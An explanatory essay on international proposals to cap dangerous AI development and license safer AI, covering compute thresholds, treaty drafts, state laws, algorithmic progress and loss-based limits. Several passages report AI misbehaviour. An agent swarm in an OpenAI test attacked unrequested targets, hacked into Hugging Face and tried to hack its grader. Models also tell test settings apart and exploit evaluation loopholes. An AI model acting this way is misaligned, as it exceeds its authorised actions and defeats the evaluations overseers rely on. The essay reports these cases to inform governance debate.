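# Capping AI development while licensing safe AI: where an international regime would draw the line

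## What would be capped, and what would be licensed?

Under proposals to cap and license artificial intelligence (AI), states would agree to forbid the most dangerous AI development, and regulators would license the AI they judge safe and useful, much as they already license medicines and aircraft. The approach attracts people who fear that developers will lose control of very capable systems but who still want the benefits of weaker or more specialised ones. Whether it works depends on the rule that decides which systems fall under the cap and which may be licensed.

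In September 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for companies to be required to get a licence before they develop an AI system and another before they release it (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He wanted to keep "controllable AI tools" for science and medicine. Many proposals of this kind apply the cap to artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI that surpasses people across most or all cognitive work. Legal texts define ASI differently, and the differences matter a lot for enforcement.

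### Cap, ban, pause, pacing and licence

A cap is a limit that no developer may cross. States could apply it to training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model), a measured capability, a kind of system or a research activity. Anything below the cap stays lawful, though it may need a licence. A ban forbids something altogether. The two overlap, because a ban on superintelligence is also a cap on AI in general, with less capable systems still allowed.

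A pause stops an activity for a set time or until some condition holds. The best-known proposal for one is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A pause can initially impose the same limits as a cap, but a pause of fixed length ends automatically, whereas a cap stays in place until states agree to change it.

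Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would instead take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A cap limits how capable AI may become, while pacing limits how fast its capability grows. Under pacing alone, a developer who goes slowly enough, and whose safety work keeps up, may eventually build AI of any capability. People who want superintelligence forbidden and people who want it approached carefully can therefore both call for a slowdown but mean different things by it.

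A licence is a regulator's prior permission to train, release or operate a system. It usually comes with conditions, and the regulator can revoke it. Anyone can usually write and sell software until a court or an agency objects, but a developer who needs a licence must get approval first. A developer cannot apply for permission to exceed a cap.

### How developers make and run a model

States could draw the line at any stage in a model's life. A modern model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A large model has many billions of weights. A training program sets them by showing the network examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights to reduce those mistakes. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computer chips can run the model.

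Pretraining comes first and has traditionally taken most of the computing power. The model reads an enormous body of text or other data and learns to predict what comes next. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. A run of 10^24 FLOP performs a trillion trillion of them. Engineers measure the result by pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. If the model gave probability *p* to the word fragment that came next, the loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over text the model has not seen. A model that always gives the right fragment a one-in-ten chance has a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a loss of about 1.6. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is 10 and 5 in these examples.) A regulator could limit the FLOP that a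 developer plans to use, before the run begins, or the loss that the run reaches. At least one proposal would limit the loss.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to turn it into a product. They fine-tune the model, which means training the existing weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, such as code that runs or a proof that passes verification. Post-training can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who obtains the weights can fine-tune the refusals away at a tiny fraction of the original cost. After post-training, a regulator can run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do a specified harmful thing, such as help make a biological weapon.

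In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less compute than the teacher needed. A rule based on the compute used in the student's own training leaves out the teacher's, so it could underestimate what the student can do.

Running a trained model is called inference. It happens each time a model answers a user's question, and also when it works for hours as an agent, taking actions on a computer with little supervision. A model's abilities can improve after training ends, with no change to its weights, because giving it more compute during inference to write out and check intermediate steps often improves its answers.

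The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in initial training. A line drawn at pretraining would therefore cover less of what matters now than in 2023, when it would have covered most of it. States could also draw the line earlier, at the research that yields better training methods, or later, at what customers may do with the product.

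### From the first calls to the autumn of 2026

Both capping and licensing AI were under public discussion by May 2023. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Days later he and two colleagues proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed a short statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. None of this led to a licensing agency. Amodei now argues that a slowdown made little sense at the time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too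 weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have since signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signers, along with public figures from the left and right. Several signers drew the two-class distinction themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Johnnie Moore asked for the rapid development of powerful tools that help cure diseases, but not of autonomous machines smarter than people. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said there that the proposal was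 "not a ban or even a moratorium" in the usual sense. He has a point, because a prohibition that ends once developers meet a safety condition is close to a licence that nobody can yet obtain.

How much work such a prohibition would stop depends on how near superintelligence is. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz understood the signers to want to prohibit only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. On that reading, the prohibition would leave nearly all current work alone if superintelligence is decades away, but it would cover some of the leading laboratories' work today if AI systems are already speeding up the design of their successors.

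Amodei believes the second of these is closer to the truth. He published his essay on pacing on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for it. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of AI agents, during a test run by OpenAI, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay almost at once, and that critics suspected a commercial motive. Hassabis also backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, noted that he, Altman and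 Musk had stopped short of helping to work out the details.

Most of these executives were asking for a slower pace rather than a cap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to a cap. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, describes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on common capability limits and keep to them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

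Governments have gone less far. As of early December 2026 no treaty caps AI development by compute, capability or anything else. The nearest texts are these:

- *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders. They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Convening is as far as it goes, and neither the United States nor China is on the list.
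- A White House accord with six AI companies, signed at the end of September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".
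- The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine states and nine companies signed on 9 November. The developers among them committed to disclosing known risks and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. No signatory accepted a limit on what it may build.

At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Some national lawmakers have gone further, with bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and the United Kingdom (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would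 also pause advanced AI and make violations punishable by up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

### What a good dividing line needs

Fauchet, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, supports a global agreement but asks exactly what the limits would be, how anyone would measure them and who would monitor compliance. Those questions suggest five requirements.

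Before harm occurs, a regulator must be able to measure whether an AI system crosses the line. Testing before sale is early enough for most products, but it may not be for AI, as the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. These are both reasons to measure earlier, during training or even planning. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, so anything a regulator measures that early will be a proxy for the danger.

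The line must also be hard for developers, and possibly the models themselves, to game. A developer could stop a training run just short of a limit, or distil a forbidden model into a permitted one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. A weak score might therefore mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that the test failed to bring it out.

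Another consideration is whether the line would stay stable as technology changes. Fauchet expects any standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two, which is fast for a treaty. The line could be stable without being a fixed number if states agreed on a procedure for moving it, but their trust in that procedure would have to outweigh their distrust of each other.

A rival state has to be able to check compliance, and this may be the hardest demand of the five. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified and independently audited. Within one country, Amodei would embed outside evaluators in each company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes them as having offices, access badges and company laptops. Washington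 and Beijing seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors that kind of access to their best laboratories. Amodei concedes the problem, and ranks possible agreements with China from the most feasible, a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, up to a speed limit on self-improving AI. A line that inspectors could check from outside the building, or with a visit that reveals few secrets, would have a large advantage.

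Finally, the line should leave useful AI available. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the American bill fails to do this, because its sponsors themselves describe current systems as having characteristics they want to prohibit. Whether or not that is a fair reading of the bill, the worry applies to any broad definition. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI, and a cap that took it away from them would probably not last long.

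These requirements conflict. The things an inspector can count early and from a distance tend to be only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Tests that measure danger more closely come late and require access to the model, which may recognise that it is being tested.

### Four systems to sort

Four cases make the choice concrete. The first looks easy and the others get harder.

(a) A specialised model, trained on labelled images, marks possible tumours on hospital scans for a radiologist and can do nothing else. Its errors can hurt patients, but medical device regulators already deal with errors of this kind, so a dividing line that forbids this model is in the wrong place.

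(b) A biological design model predicts or proposes proteins or genetic sequences. Its subject is narrow, but the capability that helps a chemist design a drug might help someone else design a toxin. Whether it counts as "specialised" is also open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, two well-known models of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI, because users can adapt such models to a variety of tasks.

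(c) A general model that is now on sale with safeguards can write, program and operate a computer for anyone with an account. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models of this kind after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The regulator has to decide whether to judge the underlying weights, with everything they can do, or the product, with its refusals and monitoring in place. That choice could change whether the model is capped or licensed.

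(d) An unreleased successor does AI research only inside the company that built it, designing experiments and writing the code for the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. A rule that takes effect only at release would not cover this model, because it has no customers and may never have any.

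## Can the line be drawn by training compute?

Training compute is the usual first choice for a dividing line because a regulator can calculate the total FLOP before the model exists, from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty around a compute limit. They would rather have limited what a trained system can do, but they settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

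Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that capability tests find only the dangers that testers think to look for. A compute limit applies whatever the danger turns out to be. It also gives negotiators a number, which leaves less to argue about than a verbal description. Scher's group cites the precedent of the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

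Compute also leaves physical traces. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines those factories depend on. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, whereas a few chips can run the finished model, so inspectors have far fewer places to watch if they want to stop training than if they want to stop use.

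A compute line also applies to the unreleased model that does AI research inside its own company, whether or not the company ever sells it. It would almost certainly exclude the tumour-marking model, because training a narrow image classifier takes very little compute by these standards.

### The draft agreement's three limits

Scher and the other drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. The draft, published in November 2025, contains three compute limits:

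- **10^22 FLOP, the monitored level.** Below it, nobody needs permission. Above it, a developer must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting, and inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. They can order a pause later if the model shows worrying abilities. In effect this is a licence to train.
- **10^24 FLOP, the prohibited level.** No developer may train above it, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body could grant for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
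- **10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training.** This is mainly for models that already existed when the agreement took effect, because the draft classes any further training of such a model as post-training.

The post-training limit exists because many models had already exceeded the prohibited level of training compute. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 that had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so states can't realistically stop people from running them, but they might stop people from modifying them heavily.

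How well a limit like this works depends on how operations are counted. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, so a developer might try to lower the total by converting many low-precision operations into fewer standard ones. To prevent this, the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. It also defines training broadly, to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and large automated searches for better settings.

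The prohibited level is low compared with existing training runs. DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have now likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit. So the draft would forbid companies from repeating runs they have already completed without disaster.

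The drafters' reason is that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". If the limit is too low, people lose some useful AI. If it is too high, a developer may train something dangerous. Barnett explains that this would be very hard to undo, because the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which anyone can copy, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to police every small cluster able to run the model, which would be much harder than stopping the training.

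This is a good argument for having a safety margin, but it doesn't establish how big the margin should be, because the same uncertainty could justify 10^23 or 10^25. The drafters call their numbers best guesses. Barnett's view in August 2026 that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous offers a rough way to judge the size. If he is right, the prohibited level is about a hundred times lower than the compute used in runs that turned out to be tolerable. Whether that margin is generous depends on how fast developers learn to do more with the same compute.

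### Sixteen chips for a week

The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip threshold comes from simple arithmetic.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At full rated speed, sixteen of them would perform 9.7 × 10^21 operations in a week (604,800 seconds), which is roughly the monitored level. Real training runs don't reach that speed because chips spend time waiting for data. At half the rated speed, the job takes about two weeks. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days even at half speed because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast.

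On the same assumptions, sixteen chips would take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily pass the monitored level, but reaching the prohibited level would be impractical, as the drafters intended.

The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is harder to enforce. A group could download a powerful open model and train it past the limit in about 73 days using sixteen chips, which the draft lets it keep hidden from inspectors. States would have to rely on informants and intelligence to find out.

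### Lines already in law

Legislators have used compute thresholds for several years to trigger duties rather than bans. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra obligations on the developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this rule as in force. An American executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP has been revoked.

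The California Legislature adopted the 10^26 figure in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A company that trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. These rules took effect on 1 January 2026.

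The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definition and a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers owners, addresses and contact people and contains no evidence that the model is safe.

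An error in a compute threshold does less harm if the threshold only triggers reporting than if it caps development. If a reporting threshold of 10^25 is too low, some companies write unnecessary reports, whereas a cap that is too low forbids useful work and one that is too high may fail completely. California's legislators knew their threshold would miss some risks. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. Negotiators who adopted 10^26 as a cap because it was already in law would be using a number that legislators chose for a different purpose.

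### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is usually called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years. The compute needed to train a model with the same abilities would fall from ten times the draft agreement's prohibited level to well below it.

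Threefold was the standard estimate for some time. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, now gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training counts, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. For a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the range looks like this:

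| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time until it fits under 10^24 | Time until it fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3× (older estimate) | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 10^22 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10^19 | 7 months | 21 months |

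At a rate of tenfold a year, the hundredfold safety margin in the draft agreement would last two years, one of which has passed. At threefold a year, it would last a little over four.

The evidence behind all of these rates is poor, as Ho admits. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. There are usually only a few such models, so the results can be absurd. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading of its own data would imply a 5^12-fold improvement each year, or about 240 million-fold. Another method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho used it in an earlier paper, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate might be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

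MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used the line-drawing method on models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought, for several reasons, that the analysis overestimated the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, all between threefold and fourfold. It is probably safest to treat threefold as possible but towards the low end, and a treaty that depends on it as fragile.

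These rates also might not hold under a cap. They come from a period when compute budgets were growing fast, by about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and some of the progress may have been a side effect of that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The move to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and the benefits of both changes grow with scale.

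If some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would miss them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the related possibility that limits on compute slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute for their experiments. Both points favour a cap, since they mean it would slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective over time.

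I would not lean on them heavily, though.

The transformer experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the results at 10^23 are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, and notes that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute. A compute cap would do little to stop people from improving their data.

### Lowering the limit

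A regime could respond to erosion by lowering the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model matched an earlier one's scores with less compute, the panel would reduce the limit. The tests would only have to measure how much ability a given amount of compute now produces, not detect any particular danger. There are precedents for revising a threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's without a full parliamentary vote, and California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update its definition, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

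But as the compute limit falls, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored has to shrink with it. If it shrinks threefold a year, sixteen chips become about five after one year and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues already expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, and they chose sixteen partly because anything lower looked increasingly infeasible. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

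Each reduction would also forbid training that was legal the year before. If the prohibited level had to drop tenfold a year, it would fall from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP within three years, and a single H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in under two weeks. The limit would then apply to hobbyists and small university groups, whom the draft's monitored level was meant to leave alone.

This is why the drafters also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. A compute cap meant to last for decades therefore depends on a second rule, covering research, that can't be defined in FLOP.

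### Training spread over many small clusters

A developer could also try to divide a forbidden run among clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. If one sixteen-chip cluster takes two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, four of them take six months and 24 take one month. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost $2 million for four clusters and $12 million for 24. These times exclude delays from sending data between sites, which could be considerable.

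The draft tries to prevent this by treating any chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and by capping the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. These rules make the scheme illegal, but inspectors still have to notice it. Barnett suggests stricter memory limits, smaller permitted clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces, but concedes that competent adversaries might disguise that traffic. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, because the machines need to exchange updates less often, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

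A 10^26 FLOP run, however, would need about 400 such clusters for six months, with chips worth about $200 million. Buying, powering and connecting that much hardware in secret would probably require a state's help. Distributed training becomes a much bigger worry once better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

### Post-training and distillation

A newer, better model can take less compute to train than its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took less than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

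The drop in training compute may have been temporary. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calculated that post-training for reasoning had grown so fast that tripling it would soon nearly triple total training compute. Post-training could not keep growing at that rate for much more than a year, and total compute would then probably start to rise again. A threshold can account for this shift if it counts compute from all stages of training. California and New York both add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run.

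Modifying an existing model is harder to control. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a 10^26 FLOP model, 1% is 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's post-training limit. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, it is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit. The limit would therefore restrict work on the very largest models, but a fairly thorough modification of a strong open model would only need approval.

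Distillation is harder still, because the student is a new model whose own training takes little compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early and very small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the same ratio held for a 10^25 FLOP teacher, which is far from certain, the student would need 3 × 10^23 FLOP and fall below the prohibited level.

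Lawmakers could respond by counting the teacher model's training compute toward the distilled model's total. An earlier State Senate version of New York's bill came close to this by treating any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The amended law leaves that clause out. The clause would have been hard to apply, because developers train on text from the web, and a lot of that text now comes from other companies' models. A regulator would have to decide how much of it a new model could train on before it counted as distilled.

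A cap would at least limit what distillation could achieve, because it would stop developers from training stronger teacher models. Existing teacher models would remain available, and many are public.

### Compute that users spend after training

All the rules so far count training compute, and no existing legal threshold covers inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a given capability, while a model that reasons at length, or tries many answers and keeps the best, might need only 10^24. A hundredfold gap would use up the draft agreement's whole safety margin.

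One answer is to count inference compute as well as training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms as a rough guide to capability. With equal weights, a hundredfold cut in training compute and a hundredfold increase in inference compute would cancel out. But nobody knows the inference figure in advance, because customers choose it, sometimes separately for each question. A regulator who included it would give up the predictability that is the main reason for using compute.

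Regulators could instead write separate rules for inference, such as requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities and keep records of heavy use. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Such rules might therefore work as conditions of a domestic licence, but the United States and China could not rely on them to verify each other's compliance. Barnett is a little more hopeful about cases where dangerous amounts of inference take a large cluster, because inspectors may already be watching it.

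Researchers raised these objections before the newer evidence came in. In 2024 Sara Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and expected fixed thresholds to fail. Others defended thresholds as a practical tool that regulators should combine with capability tests. Ansari now similarly argues that a compute threshold is a useful first screen for models that might be dangerous but isn't enough to govern them. In a licensing system, regulators would then use compute to decide which developers have to apply, and would need some other measure to decide which of them get a licence.

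## Can the line be drawn by measured capability?

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These models included some of the most capable on the market. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, so their laws for frontier models may not cover several of them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10^25 since June.

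A regulator could measure the model instead of the effort that went into it. It could check how well the model predicts text, which is possible during pretraining, or test what the finished model can do.

### A limit on prediction error

Pretraining loss, the average of −ln *p*, has this formula for a test text of *N* tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes):

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

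Here p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to the actual next fragment, given all the fragments before it. OpenAI calls L the log-perplexity. When L falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability the model assigns to the actual next fragment rises from about 40% to 47%.

OpenAI's chief scientist wants to build a shared limit on log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of what modern AI systems do comes from training a very good predictor, or equivalently a very good compressor, on a huge body of data. (The two are equivalent because a program that gives the next fragment probability *p* can store it in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better prediction makes smaller files.) On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according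 to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Developers would then agree on the next limit, which would have its own condition for being lifted. Pachocki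 has in mind an industry standard rather than a treaty, and does not say what the first limit would be or who would enforce it.

Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss does not have to be lowered every year as training becomes more efficient. If someone finds a way to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a cap of 10^24 FLOP becomes too loose, but a loss limit of 0.70 still applies. A developer can also watch the loss fall during the run and stop before reinforcement learning has taught the model to act on anything.

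However, a limit based on text loss only works for models that predict text or code. A classifier that marks tumours on scans has no text loss, and a biological design model's loss on genetic sequences is on a different scale. The limit would not apply to either, which seems right for the tumour model but doubtful for the biological one.

### How soon the limit would apply

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the 13 models that OpenAI had published. OpenAI had measured each model's loss on a fixed sample held out from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

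OpenAI's newest unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. At the older rate, this would take about 17 and 28 months. So the window in which Pachocki expects surprises might open in early 2027, or not until 2028.

Only a handful of models came after the break, so it is hard to know which rate to believe. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep rate is partly due to OpenAI catching up, and it should level off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the held-out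 sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, after GPT-4, in how its models split text.

Anthropic's figures make it less likely that the acceleration is purely an artefact. The loss of its best models fell by 0.034 in the two years to February 2025, and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026. This acceleration is milder than OpenAI's, but a different company measured it on different data.

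### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic released those figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer's reply to Pachocki. Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most basic is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, give the numbers:

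| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
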